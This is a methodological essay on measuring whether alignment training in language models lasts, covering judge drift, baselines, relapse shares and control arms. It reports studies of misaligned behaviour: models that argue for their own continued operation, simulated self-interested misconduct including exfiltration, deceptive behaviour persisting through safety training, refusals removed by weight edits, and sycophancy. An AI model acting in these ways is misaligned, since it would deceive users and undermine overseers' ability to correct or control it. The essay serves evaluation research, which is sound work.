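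A common correction is to measure the judge's error rates once, against human labels, and apply them to all later scores. Li shows that this can make the comparison less accurate. On the coding tests, using error rates from the old version raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A follow-up found that judges wrongly accepted faulty code more often when it came from more capable systems. These results are about code, but similar errors would be harder to notice in studies of conversation, which seldom have an equally objective check.

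The age of the judge may matter too. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that judges trained on older models' responses had trouble evaluating those of newer, stronger models. Judges trained on newer responses did almost as well on older ones, and sometimes better. If a team can use only one judge for both an older and a newer model, the newer judge looks like the safer choice, at least among judges trained specifically for judging. The team should still have people label a random sample of replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them.

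Before switching judges in a series of studies, researchers can compare the old and new ones on a fixed set of anchor replies from the same kind of conversation. If the new judge is stricter or milder throughout, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a constant correction. If the new judge ranks the replies differently, researchers have to re-score the old replies, because no formula can recover the old scores. If it cannot separate good replies from bad ones, the paper recommends withholding its scores. Scoring the anchor replies twice with the same judge shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

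### Comparing separate rounds of testing

Re-scoring old transcripts corrects for changes in the judge, but not for changes in how the conversations were generated. The newer test may use a different system prompt, sampling setting or model to play the user. In a multi-turn conversation, the tested model responds to the simulated user's messages, so re-scoring an old transcript cannot show how the old model would have handled the new user. In that case, researchers have to run the old model through the new procedure.

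In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) tested several checkpoints of a model for English and eight Indian languages, in rounds that ran weeks apart. They report that they could not recover which version of the test software each round had used or which items it had included. The rule for an exact match also changed in late August 2026. The old rule required the reply to be the expected answer, but the new one also accepted a longer reply that contained it, so a model that had only become wordier between two rounds would not have lost points. For the main comparison, they re-scored both checkpoints with the old rule. Elsewhere they relied on a measure of word overlap that the change did not affect.

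They had also at first used the wrong checkpoint as their baseline, a saved copy from an earlier stage of the supervised training. Reinforcement learning then appeared to raise the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by 40 points, but the gain was only 1.5 points when measured from the right checkpoint. The researchers found the mistake from the file path recorded with the test. Comparing result files had not revealed it, because nearly all the baseline scores matched.

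Even with the right baseline and a consistent rule, a score can rise because the replies suit the scorer better. The same model gained about 35 points on MATH, a set of competition problems for which the scorer requires the final answer in a box. The share of replies with a boxed answer rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. The change in boxing accounts for 95% of the gain. Raj and colleagues did not re-grade the unboxed answers, some of which may have been correct.

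Teams that test models regularly can include a reference model, whose weights they hold, in every round. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. This check works only if they rerun the model each time. Raj and colleagues used one checkpoint's scores in two comparisons, and they acknowledge that the matching scores are no evidence that conditions were the same, because both comparisons contain the same results.

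Some system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, include older models for this purpose. But when OpenAI switched to simulated conversations for GPT-5.3 Instant, re-scoring GPT-5.2 Instant's old replies could not provide a new baseline, because GPT-5.2 Instant had not taken part in those conversations.

### When the provider retires the baseline model

Researchers can re-test an old model only while it is available. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that OpenAI kept its fixed versions for only a few months and required developers to update regularly. A study with a one-year follow-up could have lost access to its baseline model before it finished. Studies of downloaded models avoid this problem.

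Without access to the old model, researchers can't extend the baseline. If critics point out that every number in a test was prime, or that the user was always wrong, researchers can't go back and test the old model on composite numbers or on users who were right. They also can't find out how it would have responded to a different system prompt, or to a note saying that the conversation was a test. If they selected items because the old model failed them, they can't sample new replies from it to estimate how much of the improvement is regression to the mean.

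Saved transcripts can still solve some of these problems. Researchers can have a new judge or human readers score them, apply a new definition of sycophancy, or look for a behaviour that nobody was studying at the time. If they also saved the system prompt and sampling settings, they can put the same prompts to the new model and compare the replies item by item. If they saved ten replies to each item, they can use five to choose the difficult items and the other five to estimate the baseline, so that the selection doesn't bias the estimate.

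For multi-turn conversations, the new model can reply to the last user message in each saved transcript, so that both models respond to the same text. This shows how the new model handles a conversation that the old one began, but not how often it would have got into that conversation. If the new model had answered the first question differently, the user might never have raised the same objection.

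## Testing whether the change lasts

Suppose a team trains a model to stop giving way to unfounded objections, runs the posttest and stores a copy of the weights. Six months later, the team runs the same test on the copy. The weights are identical, so any difference in the score comes from random sampling of the replies, the software and hardware that ran the model, or the scoring. Such differences can be large enough to mislead. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report that a gap of 8.3 percentage points between models shrank to 0.2 points when they tested the models together.

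Elapsed time alone is not evidence that a model's training is durable, because a stored checkpoint isn't exposed to anything between tests, whereas a former smoker who still doesn't smoke after six months has resisted temptation throughout. Researchers running a follow-up therefore have to specify a condition that the model has been exposed to since the posttest.

| Condition | What changes | What the follow-up tests |
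|---|---|---|
| Later training | The weights | Whether the behaviour survives further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning |
| A long conversation | The text the model is responding to | Whether the behaviour is the same on the fiftieth turn as on the first |
| A new operator's instructions | The system prompt | Whether the behaviour survives when another company builds a product on the model |
| Compression | The numerical precision of the weights | Whether a smaller, cheaper copy behaves the same way |
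| The next version | Usually almost everything | Whether the developer has kept the behaviour |

To test whether the change lasts through a long conversation, researchers can give a model the same items at the start of a chat and again after fifty turns on other subjects. They should do this with the baseline checkpoint too, because a long transcript might make any model easier to sway. They should also test compression separately, since Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, cite evidence that lowering the precision of the weights can restore knowledge that training had removed. Testing a new version of the model is the least controlled kind of follow-up because so much changes at once.

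Later training has received the most attention, and early results differed. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when users did not intend it to, while *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training. Researchers therefore can't assume that behaviour, good or bad, will last or fade. Many studies still end at the posttest. Anthropic, for instance, says it did not test whether the alignment improvements in its work on automated researchers would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

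### Durability and generalisation

A trained behaviour is durable if it remains, on the same kind of item, after something has happened to the model. It generalises if the model also shows it on new kinds of item. A low score on new kinds of item is easy to mistake for a relapse.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to put its final answers in a box, using only mathematics problems. When they asked it other kinds of question, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. The training had never carried over to those questions, so the low rate does not mean that it wore off. When every training response began with a sentence stating the general rule, the model boxed 94.5% of its answers to the same questions.

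If both the test items and the model change between posttest and follow-up, researchers can't tell which change affected the results. Suppose training cuts the rate at which a model yields to objections from 50% to 10%. The model then goes through further training, and a follow-up with newly written objections finds a rate of 20%. If the posttest checkpoint also yields to the new objections 20% of the time, the further training didn't raise the rate. Researchers who want new items at follow-up should therefore test the baseline and posttest checkpoints on them as well, which is easy if they have kept both.

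### The relapse share

For an unwanted behaviour, the relapse share is the part of the improvement that is gone by the follow-up:

relapse share = (follow-up − posttest) ÷ (baseline − posttest).

If the yielding rate is 50% at baseline, 10% at posttest and 20% at follow-up, the relapse share is

(20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10) = 25%.

A relapse share of zero means the model has kept the whole improvement, and 100% means it is back at its baseline. The share is negative if the behaviour has improved further, and above 100% if it is now worse than before the intervention. OLMo 3's rate of abandoned answers went from 78.4% at baseline to 60.5% after the intervention and 67.9% at follow-up, which gives a relapse share of 41%. Tülu 3's rate went from 59.0% to 50.9% to 45.7%, which gives −64%.

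The share of the first improvement that is later lost becomes unreliable when that improvement is small. With 500 items at each measurement and independent errors, the 25% in the invented example has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 35%. If the three rates were instead 20%, 10% and 12.5%, the share would still be 25%, but the interval would be about −11% to 61%. Testing the same items each time usually narrows the interval. Glass and colleagues calculate their intervals by repeatedly drawing a random set of prompts and using that same set for all three checkpoints.

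They altered several models to give shorter replies, then trained them further. In Qwen3 14B, the average reply fell from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, then rose to 26.8. That is a relapse share of 71%, although the replies grew by fewer than ten tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the first change had removed 84.7 tokens, the same growth would have been a relapse share of 11%. Because the share depends on the size of the first change, a study should report all three scores along with it.

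Selection can bias the relapse share in either direction. In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints, the winner scored 17.2% when its true rate was 20%. With a baseline of 50%, a fresh test of that checkpoint would on average show an apparent relapse of 9% (2.8 ÷ 32.8) before any further training. Choosing items that the model failed at baseline, by contrast, makes the relapse share too small, because it exaggerates the improvement.

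The share also counts any effect of the later training itself as relapse, and correcting for that takes a control arm.

### A behaviour that harmless training removed

The main experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy includes baseline, intervention and follow-up measurements, though it tests a model's actions in simulated scenarios rather than its ordinary conversation. It uses two checkpoints that Chloe Li and colleagues released in 2026 with their work on Model Spec Midtraining. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and here it used synthetic documents based on a written specification of how the model should think.

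Both checkpoints began as Qwen3-32B. One was only fine-tuned, on responses that Claude Opus wrote from the standpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. The other went through midtraining before fine-tuning. The philosophy was supposed to make the model less prone to self-interested misconduct, which the study measures as the average of two rates, labelled murder and exfiltration. Without this training, the model averaged between 40% and 46%, depending on the session. In one evaluation, the checkpoint with fine-tuning alone averaged 12.3% and the midtrained one averaged 4.3%.

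De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both checkpoints further on the same generic instructions, unrelated to the philosophy, and tested misconduct at several points along the way. At its worst point, the checkpoint with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the untrained model, while the midtrained one had lost 39%. De la Fuente and Conmy call the results strong evidence of the direction of the effect but not precise estimates, which seems right for a difference this large when each figure comes from a single training run.

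The further training also repaired much of the damage that the original fine-tuning had done to both models' performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Their performance had dropped partly because they often failed to finish with an answer. A team that tracked only GPQA would have seen steady progress and missed the return of the models' old misconduct.

The study measured the untrained model again but reports no run that gave it the further training. The additional comparisons in its appendix vary the method of further training and the generic data, but all start from a model that already had the behaviour. The relapse shares of 88% and 39% therefore have no control. They allow a comparison between the two checkpoints, which received identical further training, but they can't show how much of the rise in misconduct that training would have caused even in the untrained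 model.

The original Qwen3-32B wrote the responses in the further training data. Training a model on its own typical responses should not change it much, which is some reason to expect little effect from the further training. But the source of the data also makes the relapse less surprising. The examples were unrelated to the philosophy, yet every one of them showed how the model wrote before the intervention. Such data may restore both the model's old abilities and its old misconduct by making it more like the original model.

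The order of training also mattered. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy used about 10,000 of the philosophy examples and about 3,000 generic ones written by Qwen3-32B. They either mixed the two sets from the start or added the generic examples afterwards.

| Training | Misconduct | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40–46% | 70% |
| Philosophy examples only | about 2% | 48% |
| Philosophy and generic examples mixed | 4.0% | 68.7% |
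| Philosophy examples, then generic ones | 41.0% | 71.2% |

The last two rows differ by 37 points, a large gap, though its exact size is uncertain because the last row comes from an older series of runs that differed in other ways. A developer who knows that a model will need general training later might do better to include some general training material in the intervention.

### A few hundred opposing examples

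Glass and colleagues studied later training that contained a small amount of material opposed to the change. Their starting point was activation steering, which strengthens or suppresses a behaviour by altering the model's internal activity along a direction associated with it. They made the alteration permanent by editing the weights. If d is the direction, written as a column of numbers with length 1, and W is a matrix of weights that contributes to this activity, the edited matrix is

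W′ = W − ddᵀW,

which removes the part of W's output that lies along d. Two of the five models got a partial version of this edit, with a strength that varied by layer. An edit is not training, but the study otherwise follows the same sequence of measurements.

One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests, cutting the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and responses. They estimate that about 0.1% of these, or roughly 260, were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, and the average relapse share was 69%.

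The other edit shortened replies. OpenOrca contains comparatively few examples that directly oppose brevity, and the average relapse share was only 27%. Glass and colleagues conclude that a change wears off more when the later training data contain more examples that oppose it. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the fine-tuning without the 260 refusals, and they say that a study would need to vary the share of opposing examples to establish the relationship. Two of the five models accounted for all of the average relapse in brevity. One of them, SOLAR, returned fully to its original reply length, although nothing in the data obviously favored longer replies.

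The result also depends on how researchers average the shares. The 27% is the mean of the five models' separate shares, so a model with a small initial change counts as much as one with a large change. Calculating a single share from the average reply lengths (107.8, 60.7 and 68.6 tokens) gives 17%.

Reinforcement learning hardly affected either edit. The relapse share for refusals was 2%, and replies stayed as short as before. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally disturbs edits less than supervised fine-tuning, because it used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower. The same reinforcement learning did affect models without the edit, shortening their average reply from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens.

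Glass and colleagues also gave unedited models the supervised fine-tuning and measured their refusals. The average rate rose only from 90% to 94%, so the large rise in the edited models was mostly a recovery of lost refusals. The share of lost refusals recovered can be misleading on its own. SOLAR's refusal rate fell from 60% to 4% after editing and rose to 62% after fine-tuning, a relapse of slightly more than 100%, but the unedited copy reached 79% after the same training, so the edited model still refused less often.

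A follow-up has to test the behaviour itself, because inspecting the weights would have given the wrong answer in these experiments. The further training never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, even in models whose refusal behaviour had fully returned, and recovery in the weights did not correlate significantly with recovery in behaviour. The models had come to refuse again in some other way, which the study does not identify.

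### Reinforcement learning after midtraining

If documents can give a model good habits early in training, developers need to know whether those habits survive the later stages. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic with four snapshots of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had trained first on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and then on different sets of conversations. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning.

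The snapshots that had trained on the documents kept their advantage, both on tests of harmful actions and on tests of the constitution's content. But the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents, and the snapshot that hadn't trained on them improved too. The experiment shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but it didn't test whether the advantage would last through a long period of training on coding or mathematics, which might reward different habits.

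OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closer to answering that. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, one on 230,000 about AI systems that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, which used tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering and included no safety training. The third version provides the kind of comparison that de la Fuente and Conmy lacked.

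On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. In chat tests, the version trained on good examples mostly scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests that required the model to carry out tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may help by making alignment more prominent. They also say such documents may make models better at recognising tests.

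The paper emphasises that the effect weakens with distance from the documents. This is a matter of generalisation, though it might look like an effect that wore off during the reasoning training. An effect missing from the chat tests at the end may have faded, or it may never have reached chat. Telling these apart requires running the same chat tests immediately after midtraining, when the model may be as hard to test as any base model.

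### New instructions and harmful training

A new operator can change a model's behaviour within seconds by writing a different system prompt. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested how far this works for content moderation, where the model decides whether to remove or allow a post. They recorded each model's decisions with no policy, then gave it a more permissive or more restrictive one. Their "override success rate" is the share of conflicting cases in which the decision changed.

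For medical claims, a permissive policy changed 69.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions to remove, while a restrictive policy changed only 10.2% of its decisions to allow. Barreto and colleagues take this as a sign that the model strongly resists becoming stricter, but the 10.2% may greatly understate how well it complied. They counted every item the model had originally allowed as conflicting with the restrictive policy, even though that policy still permits claims with mainstream scientific support. If the model correctly kept allowing such a claim, it was counted as resisting the policy.

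A follow-up on conversation could easily repeat this mistake. If a new operator tells a chatbot to be more agreeable, some changes in its replies will simply follow that instruction. Researchers first have to decide, item by item, which behaviours should change and which should stay the same. For example, a friendlier tone would be compliance, but agreeing with a false claim would be a relapse.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used both harmful and helpful instructions in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data only. The table gives the models' average scores on five tests about health and mental health, where higher is better.

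| Instructions | Comparison model | Model trained for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions lowered the trained model's score much less than the other model's. The helpful instructions raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so training had not simply made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

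Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model with the beneficial training then lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, compared with 0.36 for a model without it. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the losses were 0.31 and 0.35. So the beneficial training did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but the bad behavior spread less to other subjects. However, the comparison model had not been through the reinforcement learning stage, and the researchers acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model harder to change.

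### Choosing the later training

The right kind of later training depends on the claim a study is meant to support. If a developer plans to follow an intervention with reinforcement learning on coding, that is the training to use. If the developer will release the weights publicly, fine-tuning on a sample of commonly used datasets is more informative. Training designed to remove the behaviour shows how much effort removal takes, which is useful for judging the risk of misuse. However, a behaviour that a deliberate attack can remove may still survive years of ordinary use.

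Researchers should search the later training data for examples that support or oppose the behaviour and report how many they find, rather than just describing the data as "benign" or "unrelated". Even a few hundred examples in a quarter of a million may matter. For a study of sycophancy, these would include conversations in which an assistant apologises for a correct answer after the user complains. Researchers should also report who wrote the responses, because text from the model's own earlier checkpoint may pull it back towards the baseline even if none of the text concerns the behaviour. Ideally, they would train separate copies of the model on three versions of the data, one without the opposing examples, one unchanged and one with ten times as many opposing examples.

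Researchers must also choose how much further training to apply. Almost any behaviour will survive if there is too little, and few are likely to survive enough opposing training. A study can avoid an arbitrary stopping point by fixing one in advance that has a practical meaning, such as the length of the developer's next training stage or the point at which accuracy on the new task stops improving. It also needs evidence that the later training changed the model, because unchanged behaviour doesn't show durability if nothing else has changed since the posttest. For de la Fuente and Conmy, the recovery on GPQA provided this evidence.

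The amount of later training depends on the learning rate as well as the number of examples, because a higher rate makes each example change the model more. The training method also matters. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an installed behaviour eroded more when they continued training the adapter that held it than when they trained a new adapter or updated all the weights at a low learning rate. These were mostly single runs, but they suggest that a behaviour can seem durable or fragile depending on which weights the later training changes.

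### Several checkpoints instead of one endpoint

Two models can reach the same relapse share in very different ways. Suppose both have a yielding rate of 50% at baseline and 10% at posttest, then go through the same further training.

| Further training examples | Yielding rate, model A | Yielding rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 13% |
| 4,000 | 20% | 20% |

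Models A and B both end with a relapse share of 25%. Model A relapsed early and then stabilized, so it may well keep the rest of the change. Model B is still relapsing and might lose the whole change after a few thousand more examples. Testing only the final checkpoints would make the two look equally durable.

Changes in behaviour can also reverse. In OpenAI's experiment, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems first improved on the multiple-choice tests during reinforcement learning and then declined. A follow-up halfway through would have found better scores than one at the end.

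Testing a model at several checkpoints, not just at the end of training, can show which stage did the damage. OLMo 3's relapse share was 18% after preference training and 41% after the reinforcement learning that followed, so both stages contributed. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia and colleagues similarly followed models through post-training. De la Fuente and Conmy cite that paper to support the view that many safety-related properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later reinforcement learning.

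But checkpoints from one run share a seed, the same data in the same order, and any chance events early in training, so they are not separate experiments. A second run might produce a different curve, even if the first has ten points and looks smooth. Glass and colleagues repeated one of their reinforcement learning runs five times from the same edited model, and the final refusal rates ranged only from 13% to 16%. That is reassuring, but only for the condition they repeated, in which behaviour had barely changed. Results may vary more between runs when later training is partway through removing a behaviour.

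More checkpoints also give researchers more chances to pick an extreme one. The 88% and 39% in the experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy are the worst points on their curves, so both are probably somewhat too high. Each misconduct score is based on about 600 simulated responses, so its standard error is about 1.9 points near a rate of 30%. With an initial improvement of 35 points, that error equals about 5 points of relapse share. If six checkpoints had the same true rate, the worst would overstate the relapse by about 7 points on average. This is far too little to explain the 49-point difference between the two models, but it could easily make two equally durable models look different. To avoid this, researchers can decide before the follow-up which checkpoint will provide the main result, and use the others to show how misconduct changed along the way.

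## Comparison with controlled evaluation

Testing the old checkpoint again beside the trained one solves many of the problems of a before-and-after study, but the study may still need other controls.

### A frozen model as its own control

The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The weights of the stored baseline checkpoint do not change, and testing leaves no trace on them.
2. Researchers can run this checkpoint at posttest, next to the trained model, with the same items, settings and judge.
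3. Any change in the service or the scoring since the original baseline then shifts both scores equally.
4. The new score of the old checkpoint is therefore the score the model would have had at posttest without the training.

If all four conditions hold, the difference between the two scores is the effect of the training, apart from chance. The first two are hardly in doubt for a downloaded model. The third is less certain because a judge can make different errors on the two models, but human labels can reveal this.

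The main objection is that the four premises, even if true, show only the effect of the training as a whole, and training always has many ingredients. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 2,000 dialogues, written by a stronger model, in which an assistant politely stands its ground. The rate at which the model yields to unfounded objections falls from 50% to 30%. The team knows that this training run lowered the rate, but not whether the examples of standing firm were responsible, because 2,000 dialogues on any subject by the same stronger model might have caused much of the drop. To find out, the team has to train another copy, because the old checkpoint had none of the ingredients and testing it again can't separate their effects.

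### Three control arms

| Control arm | What happens to the copy | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing, except that researchers test it again each time | The service, the simulated user or the judge changed |
| Continued training | The same amount of the developer's ordinary training, without the intervention | Any further training would have had this effect |
| Sham training | Training of the same form and amount, without the active content | The format, length or source of the examples had this effect |

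In the example, suppose the untrained copy still yields 50% of the time at posttest, a copy with continued training 42%, a copy with sham training 36%, and the properly trained model 30%. Of the 20-point fall, 8 points would have come from further training of any kind, 6 from the form of the examples, and 6 from the examples of standing firm. A developer deciding how to spend its training budget might care most about the 12-point difference between continued training and the intervention, but only the last 6 points would support the claim that models learn firmness from examples of firmness.

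Jagadeesh and colleagues used a continued-training arm, a comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on standard data. Sham training takes more thought to design because researchers have to decide what the active content is before they can remove it.

### Difference-in-differences

When a study has a baseline and a posttest for both arms, the usual estimate of the effect is the change in the trained arm minus the change in the control arm. Economists call this difference-in-differences. With T for the trained arm and C for the control arm, it is

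(T2 − T1) − (C2 − C1).

If both arms start from one checkpoint, T1 and C1 are the same model's score on the same test. They cancel, and the estimate reduces to

T2 − C2,

a comparison of the two posttests. Measuring the shared baseline separately for each arm would only add noise. With 500 independent items and rates near 20%, the difference between two posttest scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, while difference-in-differences with two separately measured baselines has one of 3.6. The study still needs a baseline to show how much room for change there was and to calculate a relapse share.

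The baselines don't cancel when the comparison is between products of different companies. Suppose company A updates its chatbot and company B does not, and a researcher uses B's product as the control. The estimate is then correct only if A's score would have changed by as many points as B's did had A made no update. This is the parallel trends assumption, and it can easily fail when the two products start from different levels. If A's chatbot yields 40% of the time and B's 10%, a new judge that misses a quarter of all failures will report 30% and 7.5%. The difference-in-differences is

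(30 − 40) − (7.5 − 10) = −7.5,

an apparent improvement of 7.5 points when neither chatbot has changed. B may also have made changes of its own that nobody announced. Several baseline measurements of both products would make the assumption easier to check, because a researcher could see whether their scores had moved in parallel before the update. With two branches of one checkpoint, nobody has to assume this.

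### The training run as the unit

A training recipe can produce different models when only the seed changes. In the study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, accuracy across three runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of 27.8 points. A claim about a recipe therefore needs several runs in each arm, and the sample size is the number of runs.

Suppose the trained arm yields 6 points less often than the control arm, and the runs within each arm have a standard deviation of 4 points. With n runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval extends

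t × 4 × √(2/n)

points to each side, where t comes from Student's distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough idea of how much runs vary.

| Runs per arm | Half-width of the interval | Interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.2 points | −11.2 to 23.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 points | −3.1 to 15.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 0.2 to 11.8 |
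| 10 | 3.8 points | 2.2 to 9.8 |

With three runs per arm, the 6-point difference could easily be due to luck. Ten times as many test items would hardly help, because they would only measure the same six models more exactly. With one run per arm, the study can't estimate the variation between seeds, and an interval based on items alone applies only to the two models tested. A company could use that interval to choose which of the two to release, but it isn't enough for a paper to recommend the training recipe.

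### Two sham-training experiments

The answer-boxing experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy shows how large an effect sham training can have. A small model trained to box its answers to mathematics questions boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training response began by stating the rule, that figure rose to 94.5%. Stating the rule seems to have taught the model to apply it everywhere.

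The researchers then replaced the rule with a sentence stating only that the question comes from a larger set of problems. The model boxed 62.5% of its answers to the new kinds of question. An irrelevant sentence could produce 52 points of the 84-point gain, and the researchers say they have no explanation for this. All three figures are averages over three seeds.

The result also depends on which irrelevant filler sentence is used for comparison. The rate ranged from 21.5% to 62.5% across the fillers tested, so the estimated contribution of the rule's content ranges from 32 to 73 percentage points. No filler produced as high a rate as the rule, which is good evidence that the rule's meaning mattered. But a study that used only one filler could have reported either extreme, so it is worth trying several.

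A sham can also keep some of the active ingredient. In the same paper, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to argue for its own continued operation. The control responses left out the model's personal stake in surviving but still recommended keeping it running for practical reasons, such as unfinished work. As they point out, this means the comparison doesn't test having reasons against having none.

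Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on real conversations in which another model had rewritten the replies to sound warmer. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Fine-tuning of any kind might have had this effect, so as a control they also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, with the same settings. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before training, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions.

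According to the earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the researchers made the two datasets with GPT-4o. They asked it to make the original replies as warm as possible without changing the facts, then to strip the warmth from the result. In the cold prompt, they also asked for concise, direct and information-focused replies, so the two sets differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge.

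Fine-tuning on these conversations may change a model's error rate whatever the style of the replies. Each model's total change is the sum of this general effect and the added effect of its warm or cold style. If the cold models' error rate stays about the same, both effects may be near zero for them, or fine-tuning may add errors that the concise, factual style offsets. In the second case, part of the warm models' increase in errors would come from fine-tuning itself rather than from warmth. Training another copy on the original replies, or on a neutral rewrite, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

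Other evidence in the preprint makes the second case less likely. The researchers used the system prompt to tell two of the original models to be warm, without any training, and errors also rose, by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other when the user held a false belief. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning, but g can't have contributed to it.

### One study read with and without its controls

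Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran enough arms and measurements for a reader to compare the two approaches on the same data. They studied cues, hints such as "I believe the answer is B" that come with no valid evidence. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with the cue as without it. The researchers compared four methods:

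- BCT trains the model to repeat, when it sees the cue, the answer it gave without it.
- ACT makes the model's internal activity on the two prompts similar.
- AttCT does the same for attention, the part of the computation that determines how much each token draws on the others.
- RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

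Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, with three seeds per method. The table shows what percentage of the model's correct answers changed when a wrong cue of the trained type was added. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Training | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| BCT | 11.6 ± 2.4 | 35.0 ± 5.0 |
| ACT | 24.1 ± 1.2 | 23.6 ± 2.9 |
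| AttCT | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 27.4 ± 1.4 |
| RMCT | 9.1 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.9 |
| Self-training control | 23.7 | 59.2 |

Without the last row, this is a successful before-and-after study. Every method made both models follow the cue less, and average accuracy without the cue fell by at most five points. The least certain result is the 20-point fall in cue-following for BCT on Llama. With each seed treated as one observation, the three runs have a standard deviation of 5.0 points. That gives an interval of about 12 points on either side of the fall, which excludes zero.

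The self-training control is a sham-training arm for BCT. It uses the same target answers and general instruction data, but its training prompts contain no cue, so the model never practises ignoring one. On Gemma, the control still cut cue following by 25.3 points, about two thirds of BCT's 37.4-point reduction. Only the remaining 12 points are specific to training with the cue. The researchers had predicted that the control would achieve less than half of BCT's reduction. The estimate of two thirds is higher, but its confidence interval includes one half.

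Accuracy without the cue also fell in the control, from 45.4% to 37.2%, so part of the control's apparent improvement may come from counting a different set of questions.

On Llama, the control had the opposite effect, slightly increasing cue following, so BCT's advantage was 24 points over the control and 20 points over the baseline. The gap between the two comparisons was larger on five types of cue that were not in the training. Llama followed those cues 42.1% of the time both before and after BCT, but 54.5% of the time after self-training. Training with the cue may therefore have prevented a rise that the rest of the training would have caused, which a study without a control would have missed. The control used the learning rate chosen for BCT, so a better-tuned control might have behaved differently.

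Gupta and colleagues also took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and gave it a cue to either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, Gemma followed the correct cue 62% of the time and the wrong cue 57% of the time. After BCT, the rates were 6% and 5%. With all four methods and on both models, the two rates fell by similar amounts, within 7 percentage points of each other, so the models had learned to ignore the cue whether or not it was right.

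By Shapira and colleagues' standard, the model is correct to ignore both right and wrong cues, because neither comes with evidence. But a user who happens to be right is now less likely to succeed in correcting the model. The researchers tried to avoid this by making the BCT targets depend on whether the cue was right. This mostly weakened the whole effect, so the models also resisted wrong cues less.

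The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared in the prompt. In training, the cue always came before the question. With the cue in that position, ACT removed 92% of Gemma's cue following, but with the cue at the end of the prompt it removed only 9%. BCT increased how often Llama followed cues at the end. No control arm would have revealed this without test items with the cue in a different position.

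RMCT's strong result on Gemma has another partial explanation. After training, the model answered D on 54% of the questions without a cue, and a model that favours D will seldom follow a cue to A. To allow for this, the researchers adjusted the original model's answer probabilities until it chose each letter about as often as the RMCT model did. This adjustment alone lowered the original model's cue following to 33.6%, compared with 9.8% for RMCT in the same analysis. This kind of calculated control takes much less compute than a training run, but it can only remove influences that someone has thought of.

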